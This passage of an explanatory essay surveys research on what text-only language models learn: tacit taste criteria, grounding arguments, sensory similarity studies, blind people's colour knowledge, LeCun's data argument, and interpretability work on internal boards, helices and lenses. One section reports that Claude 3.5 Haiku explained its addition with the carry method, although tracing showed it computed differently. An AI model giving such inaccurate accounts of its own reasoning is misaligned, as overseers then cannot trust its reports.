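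The group of 65 also depends on choices in the analysis. Combining the same 240 judgements into a capability score differently reduces the group to 12, while using only the models' rank order increases it to 273. When Spangher and colleagues repeated the analysis on each half of the texts, only 15 of the 65 criteria flattened out below the threshold both times. So there may well be a group of difficult criteria, but it is hard to say which criteria belong to it.

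Predictions about stronger models are uncertain too. For 99% of the rising criteria, the data don't determine where the curve will flatten out. Spangher and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, which is much more capable than any of the 14 models, and all 65 criteria stayed below the threshold, but so did 64 of the 65 comparison criteria. GPT-5.6 applied the simple rules better than the strongest of the 14 but agreed less with the group as a whole, so a model that is better at applying a definition can score lower on this measure.

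Some of the difficult criteria may have looked inexpressible only because the test texts were too short. The researchers first tested the humour criteria on short jokes from Reddit, and a one-line joke has little room for parody or a comic persona. They then repeated the reconstruction test on humour pieces of 250 to 1,500 words from the McSweeney's archive. For the 17 difficult criteria that they could score on both kinds of text, the shared information rose by 0.066 bits on average, while the comparison criteria changed very little. Criteria that depend on an audience, such as whether a joke will go viral, did not improve.

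The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. Spangher and colleagues looked for published studies of how well people agree on the 65 criteria and found them for 37. People showed moderate to high agreement on 28, which is 76% of those 37, as the paper reports, but only 43% of all 65. The high figures came from trained coders using a written codebook, so people may be able to explain at least some of these concepts to each other in words. Low human agreement also doesn't always mean that models struggle. People agreed poorly on 53% of 679 criteria that models could transmit or were getting better at.

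### Four examples or thousands

In a companion paper, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether anyone can put people's taste into words. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people had judged them, such as which papers a conference accepted and which jokes got the most votes. They compared three ways of predicting these judgements. The first used only features that a program can check. The second added criteria in plain language, which a language model applied to each text. The third trained a model directly on the texts and the judgements.

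In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, the criteria in words accounted for at least 85% of what the trained model could predict. In humour, fiction and peer review, they accounted for between 61% and 85%. The gap was larger when more people took part in the judgement, as one would expect if some of the knowledge is collective. The results on humour are hard to interpret, because the paper puts humour in the lower group but also calls it highly articulable. The researchers don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. The trained model might be using irrelevant cues that they failed to remove, or there might be good criteria that nobody has thought of.

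Four examples added almost nothing in the first paper, while training on thousands in the second revealed patterns that the best available criteria missed. These results seem to disagree, but the difference in methods may explain why. The first paper put its examples in a prompt, which leaves a model's weights unchanged, so they could only help the model use what it had already learned. The second used them for training, which changes the weights. People learn taste in a similar way, by reading a great deal and seeing what others admire. Insofar as the patterns the criteria missed reflect real taste, a model can learn from text something that nobody has managed to put into words.

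### Chess without words

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match reported in 2018, it beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, 155 times and lost 6 games. It was trained without text and produced none, so any concepts it had were not verbal. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues report trying to extract some of these concepts and teach them to people.

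They looked for concepts as directions in AlphaZero's activations. One method compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had searched and rejected, and found a direction that separated them. Most of the directions found this way were no use for teaching. To pick out the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. They also selected for concepts that seemed absent from human games.

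Four top grandmasters then took part in a study. They first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, but with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had on the first set.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The players also may not have learned the concepts the researchers had found in the network. Even so, the study suggests that people can learn something from a machine by example when neither has a word for it. The grandmasters had decades of chess experience to help them see what the examples had in common. The examples would also fit easily into text, since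 a chess position takes only a few dozen characters. So this knowledge might lie outside language and still be learnable by a text-only model that read enough games.

### A skill learned by doing

Bodily skills are harder for such a model to learn, because people rarely write down the movements. Robots can learn these skills from other data. In November 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence reported that it had trained robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso with a professional machine. The program that controls them builds on a model already trained on text and images. It first learned from recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The robots then practised on their own, with people taking over to correct mistakes. A separate network estimated how close each attempt was to success, so that the program could learn which actions had helped.

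According to the company, learning from practice more than doubled the number of tasks the robots completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs, and roughly halved their failure rate. Nobody had to write rules for how far to pull a sleeve. This fits Collins's view that machines can reproduce somatic tacit knowledge. It is also a further problem for Dreyfus's claim about rules, although the robots needed a kind of body to learn the skill.

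The robots started with what their model had learned from words and pictures, but they needed records of movement to become skilled. A text-only model doesn't receive those records unless someone writes out the positions of the robot's arms as numbers. Without them, it can probably still explain how to fold a shirt as well as a good instructor, but it would have to work out the movements from explanations like its own.

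## What can be learned about perception from text alone

A text-only model has read many descriptions of colours, sounds and smells but has never perceived any of them. Several philosophers and linguists have argued that no number of descriptions is enough. Psychologists and computer scientists have since measured how much models learn from them. People blind from birth offer a human comparison, because they too learn about colour mostly from what others say.

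### The dictionary, the octopus and the colour scientist

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unfamiliar characters with other unfamiliar characters, so she could look things up forever without finding out what any of them stood for. Harnad's solution was to connect some words with the senses. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a definition that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will then recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. Harnad therefore accepts that people learn many words from other words, but he objects to a system in which no word is connected to anything except more words. His *Language writ large* (2025) places ChatGPT in this category, and suggests that some of its apparent depth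 comes from constraints that language itself has at a very large scale.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form (the marks or sounds of a language) cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who chat over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. The octopus can pass as that islander in small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it has no useful reply.

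The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has not held up well. Current models give sensible answers to questions about bears and sticks. The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas models learn from what millions of people have written, including advice on bears. Bender and Koller could still maintain that a model's words mean nothing to it, even if it never made a mistake, but that claim would no longer imply that the model lacks any particular information. They also accept that a system might learn some meaning from data that contain more than form, such as computer programs paired with tests of what they should do.

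Jackson's story of Mary is about experience rather than meaning. Before she leaves her black-and-white room, Mary knows which wavelengths look red to people, that ripe tomatoes are red, and that orange looks more like red than like blue. When she sees a tomato, she finds out what red looks like. Jackson originally argued that this is a new fact, but he later gave up that view. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that she gains an ability instead, as do Ji and colleagues.

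On either view, Mary had already learned from books and black-and-white television how colours relate to each other and to everything else. The thought experiment's premise is that descriptions can teach this much, and the only question is whether they can also teach what red looks like. But Mary's library was complete, and people write down only some of what they see, so experiments are needed to find out how much a model can learn from existing text.

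### Can anything think without senses?

Some people argue that thinking requires a capacity to sense, so a text-only model, which has no such capacity, cannot think. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the first premise, arguing that there could in principle be a "pure thinker" that cannot sense. Avicenna had a similar idea in the eleventh century, when he imagined a man who comes into existence floating in the air without any sensations, and argued that the man would still know that he exists.

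Chalmers also argues that there are significant limits on what a pure thinker could think about. Mathematics is probably the easiest subject to imagine it thinking about, and the look of red the hardest. He argues that language models' lack of senses does not prove that they don't think, but he does not claim that they do. Pavlick's *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) takes a similar position. Researchers still disagree about how much human concepts depend on the senses, so she proposes testing whether models represent concepts in measurably different ways from systems that have senses.

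In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), the cognitive scientist Barenholtz argues that the meaning of words is not grounded in the world. He compares the internet to a set of tablets in an unknown script, where archaeologists discover that the left side of each tablet predicts the right side. A model represents "red" only by its position relative to words like "orange", "blood" and "firetruck", yet it learns to use language. He thinks such relations between words are also the best explanation of how language works in people.

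Words can be predicted from other words and still depend on the world. "Red" often appears near "firetruck" because people paint most fire engines red. If they had painted them green, the model would have learned a different pattern from the text. John Bishop, who commented on the essay, objects on behalf of the linguist Roy Harris that a model finds structure in an archive of past language use, not in language itself. A reader can learn about the world from such an archive, much as a scientist can learn about past rainfall from tree rings.

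### Comparing patterns of similarity

Nobody can hold a model's idea of red next to a person's to see whether they match. Researchers compare relations between colours instead. They collect ratings of how similar each pair of items is, from people and from a model, and check whether the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Here are some invented ratings of three colours, on a scale from 0 to 1:

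| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| red and blue | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| orange and blue | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The usual measure is the correlation r, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Write h for a human rating, m for the model's rating of the same pair, and h̄ and m̄ for the averages. Then

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √( Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)² )

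The averages are 0.4 for the people and 0.6 for each model. For Model A, the numerator is 0.4 × 0.3 + (−0.1) × (−0.1) + (−0.3) × (−0.2) = 0.19 and the denominator is √(0.26 × 0.14) ≈ 0.191, so r is about 0.996. Model A rates every pair as more similar than people do, but this doesn't matter because the pattern is the same. Model B places red close to blue, and its r is about −0.05.

Three pairs could easily match by chance, so real studies use more items. Fourteen colours, for example, make 91 pairs. Researchers can use distances between a model's activations instead of its answers.

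Even a perfect correlation would not answer Mary's question. If colours were evenly spaced around a wheel, swapping each colour with its opposite would preserve all the similarities between them. The method can therefore show that a model has learned how colours relate to each other, which Mary knew before she left her room, but it cannot show that the model has learned what any colour looks like.

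### Colours, tones and tastes

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, used this method on three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their six "modalities" come from three senses: hearing, sight and taste. They described each pair of items in text, gave three human ratings as examples, and asked the model to rate the pair ten times. These are some of the highest correlations they report between the models' average ratings and people's:

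| Domain | Items | Correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The lower figures do not all mean that the models did badly. When the researchers split the human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch. GPT-4 did about as well as people on both. The human ratings for these two domains were new, so the models could not have memorised them.

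The models reproduced some finer details too. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, although notes closer together differ less in frequency. The models' similarity ratings also jumped at exactly twelve semitones, or one octave. They could have learned this from books on music, as a deaf reader might.

The result for colours is less impressive than it looks, because the prompts identified colours by their hexadecimal codes, which a model can compare by arithmetic. In a test that is harder to pass with arithmetic, Marjieh and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the codes for 330 colours and asked it to name each one from a list of fifteen terms, in English and in Russian. Russian has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). GPT-4 most often chose *goluboy* for 33 of the colours and *siniy* for 18, while Russian speakers most often chose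 them for 26 and 29. So it had learned roughly how each language divides up the colours, but it made clear errors. In English, for example, it most often chose "turquoise" for 46 colours, while people did so for 15.

Marjieh and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, since a better model might extract more. They attribute GPT-4's advantage over the other two models to better training on text rather than to its training on images. Images should have helped more with colour than with taste, but GPT-4's advantage over the average of the other two was 0.15 for colour and 0.16 for both pitch and taste.

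### How much does a flower smell?

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, studied everyday words instead of colours and tones. They compared models with two collections of human ratings, which together cover about 4,442 words. In one, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how exciting or how large the thing seems. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses (including the sense of what is happening inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body. For example, they rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

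The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. For each model and quality, they checked whether the gap between the model's ratings and individual people's was larger than the gap between one person's ratings and another's. They found no evidence of a larger gap in 16 of 28 comparisons for the general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily actions. All six of these results for the senses and bodily actions came from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that text describes movement less often, or that concepts of action depend more on having a body.

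They also looked at whether training on images helps. GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained on text alone. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the qualities that people associate most with vision. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between qualities, compared with about 26% for Gemini and PaLM. But the models also differ in their training text and design. In contrast, Marjieh and colleagues had found no special gain for colour in GPT-4. Training the same model with and without images would be a better test.

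A later experiment makes poor agreement with human ratings harder to interpret. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, the lowest for any sense. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, so a lack of pictures can't explain the result.

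Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. The match between its overall pattern of similarities between words and the human pattern rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.577. The training ratings didn't cover the test words, so what the model knew about them must have come from its earlier training. It had apparently learned a good deal about what things look and sound like without being able to express it on a five-point scale. But training it to answer questions about the same kind of information hardly improved its ratings.

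These models are now old, but newer ones still don't fully match people. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), larger GPT models gave ratings closer to people's than GPT-3.5 did. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 frontier and open models on abstract words, which people associate with sensations, feelings and social situations. Larger models' ratings matched people's more closely. But when the models had to generate associations themselves, the correlation with people's answers never exceeded 0.37, compared with a human ceiling above 0.9. A model can therefore give reasonable answers to questions about the senses without mentioning them unprompted.

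### Do text models and image models converge?

Researchers can also compare a language model with a vision model that has seen only images. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, whether they learn from text or images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and tested it on captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption. The score is the average share of pictures in the first group whose captions are in the second. Huh and colleagues found that better language models matched vision models more closely.

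Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that the test used only 1,024 pictures. In a collection that small, the closest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. With a larger collection, a vision model might match it to a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. When they compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, with OpenLlama, a small language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Even 0.008 is far above chance, which is less than one in a million, and the score remained stable when the groups grew in proportion to the collection. Text and image models therefore seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently.

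Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, find more agreement when the captions are better. They compared 21 language models, including several from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with a newer vision model. A language model's score on a general knowledge test correlated with how well it matched the vision model at 0.66 for careful human-written descriptions and 0.46 for noisy Wikipedia captions. The best pairs of text and image models had match scores above 0.3, higher than CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Two models of the same kind scored around 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pictures at a time, so they do not answer the objection about detail.

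Similarity scores can also be misleadingly high for untrained networks, apparently because the networks share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with each other using a different measure, and reports a score of 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones.

An experiment that changes a model's activations avoids this problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) takes the direction in a text-only model's activations that makes a particular word more likely, applies a rotation fitted on other words, and adds the result to a vision-language model's activations for one part of a picture. This changes what object the model reports in that part of the picture, but not elsewhere. This is better evidence that the text-only model has learned something usable for vision. However, vision-language models usually contain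 a language model, so the two models are less independent than a language model and DINOv2.

### Asking a text-only model to see

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, tested whether a prompt could bring out more of what a model has learned about the senses. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, all trained only on text. They gave each model a caption, sometimes with an instruction to imagine seeing or hearing what it described, and had the model continue for 128 tokens. They then averaged the model's activations over the continuation and compared them with a vision model's (DINOv2) activations for the captioned picture, or an audio model's for the captioned sound.

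Telling the largest model to see brought it closer to the vision model and further from the audio model, and telling it to hear did the reverse. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without an instruction, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to see, the model described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the caption's neighbours were other dishes. Adding random visual words to the captions made the match worse, so the model needed details that suited the scene.

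The instruction to imagine the scene helped when the model wrote a description, but not when it only read the caption. This suggests that the model has more information about how things look than it uses in a single pass, and that putting this information into words helps the model use it. The practical benefit was small. On 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures for which the model had only captions, the instruction raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14. The instruction could help the model use what a caption implied, but couldn't supply details the caption left out.

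### What people blind from birth know

In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people. The participants ranked animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour.

The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that they have fur and wings, but she can't infer in the same way that elephants are grey, so she has to rely on someone having mentioned it. The blind participants differed most from sighted people on colour, even though the researchers found that sighted people could put colour into words more easily than shape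 or texture. If the blind participants had learned about animals mainly by remembering what others told them, they should have done best on whatever is easiest to describe.

In a 2021 study, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind people also understand why things have the colours they do. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups judged that two bananas are more likely to have the same colour than two cars, and both made similar inferences about invented objects. Language therefore seems to teach general explanations better than arbitrary facts. A language model has an advantage over blind people in learning such facts, since it is trained on far more sentences about bananas than anyone could hear.

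Blind people can also learn how colours relate to one another. Gloria Marmor reported in 1978 that when students blind from early life judged the similarity of colour names, their judgements roughly reproduced the colour wheel. In 2007, Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill asked people which of three items was least like the other two. Colour influenced how sighted people grouped fruit and vegetables, but not how blind people did, even those who knew the colours. Similarly, the models in *The Grounding Gap* showed more knowledge of sensations in ratings than in free association.

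A blind person has an advantage over a text-only model, because she can feel an elephant's skin and hear how large it is when it walks. These experiences give her a notion of shape and texture that helps her understand what people say about sight. A text-only model has no senses to start from. What blind people know about sight therefore shows that people can learn a lot about one sense from language and their other senses, but it can't show what language would teach someone with no senses.

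### LeCun's hundred terabytes

Yann LeCun has a different objection, based on the amount of data. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024), he says that a language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. Over those 57.6 million seconds, the child would have received about 1,150 terabytes, or 58 times as much as the model.

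A Chinese news report, 杨's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), relays a later version with different figures. LeCun now puts the text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, and the optic nerve at 2 megabytes a second:

- text: 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes
- vision: 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

Both calculations are correct, but the ratio of the child's visual data to the text has fallen from 58 to about 1.3, mostly because the estimate for the optic nerve is now a tenth of what it was. The argument is now that a single child takes in as much data through the eyes in four years as all the public text on the internet contains, rather than that text is tiny by comparison. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

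But bytes measure the space data take up, not how much a learner can get from them. A child who stares at a blank ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's later estimate, while the text of a physics textbook might take up one megabyte. Much of what the eye sends to the brain repeats what it sent a moment earlier.

LeCun has answered in talks that this repetition is an advantage. A system that learns by prediction can only find structure where one part of the data helps to predict another, and it would learn nothing from perfectly compressed data, which look random. This is a good reply to the idea that repetitive data are useless, and it explains how a child can learn from video-like input, but it doesn't show that text lacks what the child learns.

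People blind from birth are a bigger problem for the calculation, because they receive almost none of the 115 terabytes yet can still reach full human intelligence. The lack of visual data therefore cannot by itself explain why a language model falls short of it. LeCun's supporters can reply that blind children still learn from touch, hearing and their own movements. This reasonably defends the view that intelligence needs some contact with the physical world, but it relies on the kind of contact rather than the number of bytes.

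LeCun's research also relies on more than the number of bytes. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. He has proposed a design called JEPA for this purpose. A JEPA system is given part of a video and predicts an abstract representation of the rest, not the pixels. It can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. If this is the right way to learn from video, most of the bytes in LeCun's comparison are not worth predicting.

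Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025 while LeCun was still at the company, gives this approach some support. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. LeCun's case against text is strongest for physical skills like these.

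## What models represent inside, with and without words

The argument's fourth premise is that a language model reasons in language. This is true of a written chain of thought, but a model also computes between one token and the next, and we can't tell from its output what form that computation takes. In the activations, researchers have found representations in the form of game boards, maps, dials and curves. They have also found a small set of directions tied to particular words, which matters more for reasoning than its size would suggest.

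### Finding information and showing that a model uses it

To find out whether an activation contains some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small program that tries to predict the information from the activation. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the activation, and training determines the weights w and the constant b. For example, researchers might train the probe on activations from many Spanish and French passages, so that it gives Spanish passages positive scores and French passages negative scores. If it then sorts new passages correctly, the activations contain information about which language a passage is in. The weights also define a direction along which Spanish and French differ.

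A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't represent the property, because the probe itself may learn to compute it. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave words random labels, which the model could not have learned in training, and found that powerful probes could still learn many of them. Information can also be present without affecting what the model does, just as a passenger can estimate a car's speed from engine noise that doesn't help move the car.

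To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change the activation h and let the remaining layers run. If v is a direction of length 1, they can strengthen it by replacing h with h + αv, or remove it by replacing h with h − (h·v)v. The experiment that made a model answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" was an intervention of this kind. Such changes can produce activations that no real text would, so the evidence is most convincing when the output changes in the specific way the researchers predicted.

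### A board, a map and a calendar

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on about 20 million games of Othello, written as lists of moves. Othello players turn over their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own, so working out the colour of a disc means following the whole game. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board, but almost all the moves the model predicted were legal.

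Li and colleagues found that a small neural network, used as a probe, could read the state of each square from the model's activations with about 98% accuracy. They then changed the activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that position, so the model was using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

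Linear probes had done badly, apparently because the researchers had trained them to distinguish black discs from white, as a person would. In 2023, Neel Nanda found that a linear probe works very well if it instead distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. The model predicts moves for both sides in turn, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful to it than colours.

Later work suggests that such boards can be incomplete. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further to reconstruct the board. The models sometimes got discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. They seemed to have kept what they needed to predict moves, but not necessarily the rest of the board.

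In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for similar structure in models trained on ordinary text. They gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For places around the world, the best probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in position. Other probes estimated when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out.

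The map is weaker evidence than Othello-GPT's board, because the probes were trained on real coordinates and the researchers did little to test whether the models used the map. When they left whole regions out of a probe's training, it placed cities there much less accurately, though still better than chance. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan had already recovered the rough positions of American cities from statistics about which words occur together. The map might therefore be partly a by-product of learning which places people mention in similar contexts.

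There is better evidence that models use an internal representation of the calendar. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that two text-only models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Moving an activation around the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

### Numbers on a helix

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, add whole numbers below 100. They found that they could approximate the activation for a number a by combining these quantities:

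a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The cosine and sine give the position of a hand on a dial with T marks. The number a also contributes directly, so the points rise as they go round, forming a helix.

On the dial with ten marks, the hand shows the last digit, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the hands point to 6 and 9, at 216 and 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. A network doesn't have to know the angles to do this, because it can calculate the new position from the old ones:

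cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' activations for a number with the fitted helix, the models kept much of their ability to add. The researchers could not fully explain how the perceptrons combine two helices into one, but the models' method is quite unlike the one taught in school. It emerged in training, without anyone designing it, because it helps to predict the answers to sums.

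### Where to end a line

Text printed in a narrow column breaks when the next word won't fit. To predict the break, a model has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains, although it sees tokens of different lengths and no page. In October 2025, Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Suppose that the earlier lines are 40 characters wide, the current line has 35 characters, and the next word is likely to be "painting". The process works roughly like this:

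1. In the early layers, attention adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, which gives 35.
2. The model works out the width of the earlier lines in a similar way, which gives 40.
3. Each of these numbers is a point on a curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the two points line up when the line is nearly full. Different heads respond at different distances from the edge, and together they indicate that about 5 characters remain.
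4. Later layers represent the space that remains and the length of the next word in directions nearly at right angles to each other. On the plane these directions form, a straight line separates words that fit from words that don't.
5. "Painting" needs nine characters, including the space before it, so the model predicts a line break.

The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for every count. On a straight line, 35 and 36 would be hard to tell apart unless the line were very long. Separate directions would take up well over a hundred dimensions. The curve uses about six, and keeps neighbouring counts close together but distinguishable. Interfering with those dimensions mostly affected the model's predictions of line breaks, so the model uses the curve to make them.

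### How Claude adds, and how it explains adding

In the study that traced the Dallas question, Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They found two main paths running in parallel. One estimates the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out exactly that the sum ends in 5. Later layers combine the two results to get 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close enough to 92.

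The model uses some of the same machinery when nobody has asked it to add, such as when it predicts that volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 came out in 1995.

When asked how it got 95, the model answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but nothing like it appeared in the tracing.

One could call this tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, since the model can add but can't explain how it does so. But a cyclist who can't explain how she balances usually knows that she can't, whereas the model fluently and correctly described a method it had not used. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare this with cases in which people invent reasons for what they did. In choice blindness experiments, for instance, people may defend a choice they never made.

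The model most likely learned the explanation from people. Its training text contains many accounts of carrying the one, but none of what happens inside its own layers. Researchers could test this by training a similar model on text in which people always describe a different method of addition. If the new model's explanation changed but its computation did not, the explanation must have come from the text.

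These two interpretations are compatible, because the model's method is tacit and its explanation is borrowed. But the method can still be put into words, since Lindsey and colleagues describe it in a few sentences. The example is also evidence against the idea that a model computes in silent English, because we would then expect to find it carrying the one.

### A lens for unspoken words

Unlike dials and curves, other parts of the activations are closely tied to words. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding what a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Gurnee and colleagues used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

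An older method, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally turns the top layer's vector into scores for tokens. It often works in late layers but produces gibberish in earlier ones, which represent information differently. The Jacobian lens adds a translation. A Jacobian is a table showing how a small change in each number of one vector would change each number of another. For layer ℓ, the lens uses

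J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(top, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

This measures how changing the activation at position t would affect the top layer at the same position or a later one, t′. The readout is then

lens(h) = softmax( W × norm( J(ℓ) × h ) )

Here W is the model's usual output matrix, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

The average covers a thousand passages of 128 tokens, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. Averaging is essential because a representation can have an unusual effect in a particular sentence. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the activity that represents a spider makes the model more likely to write "8". Across many unrelated texts, the same activity mostly makes the model more likely to write "spider". A Jacobian computed from this sentence alone would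 mix the two effects, but the average keeps the general effect.

With this sentence, "spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 such questions, swapping produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, applies both lenses to a similar sentence in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" top at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

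### The J-space

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction, v. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all vectors that one can build from a small number of these directions:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k

The amounts a₁ to a_k cannot be negative, and k is usually at most 25. Without a limit on k, far more of the possible activations would fit the definition, whatever they represented, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has dimensions.

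Activations lie only partly in the J-space. The best combination of about 25 J-space directions accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, beyond what random directions would explain. *J-Space* points out that this doesn't mean the J-space contains 10% of the information.

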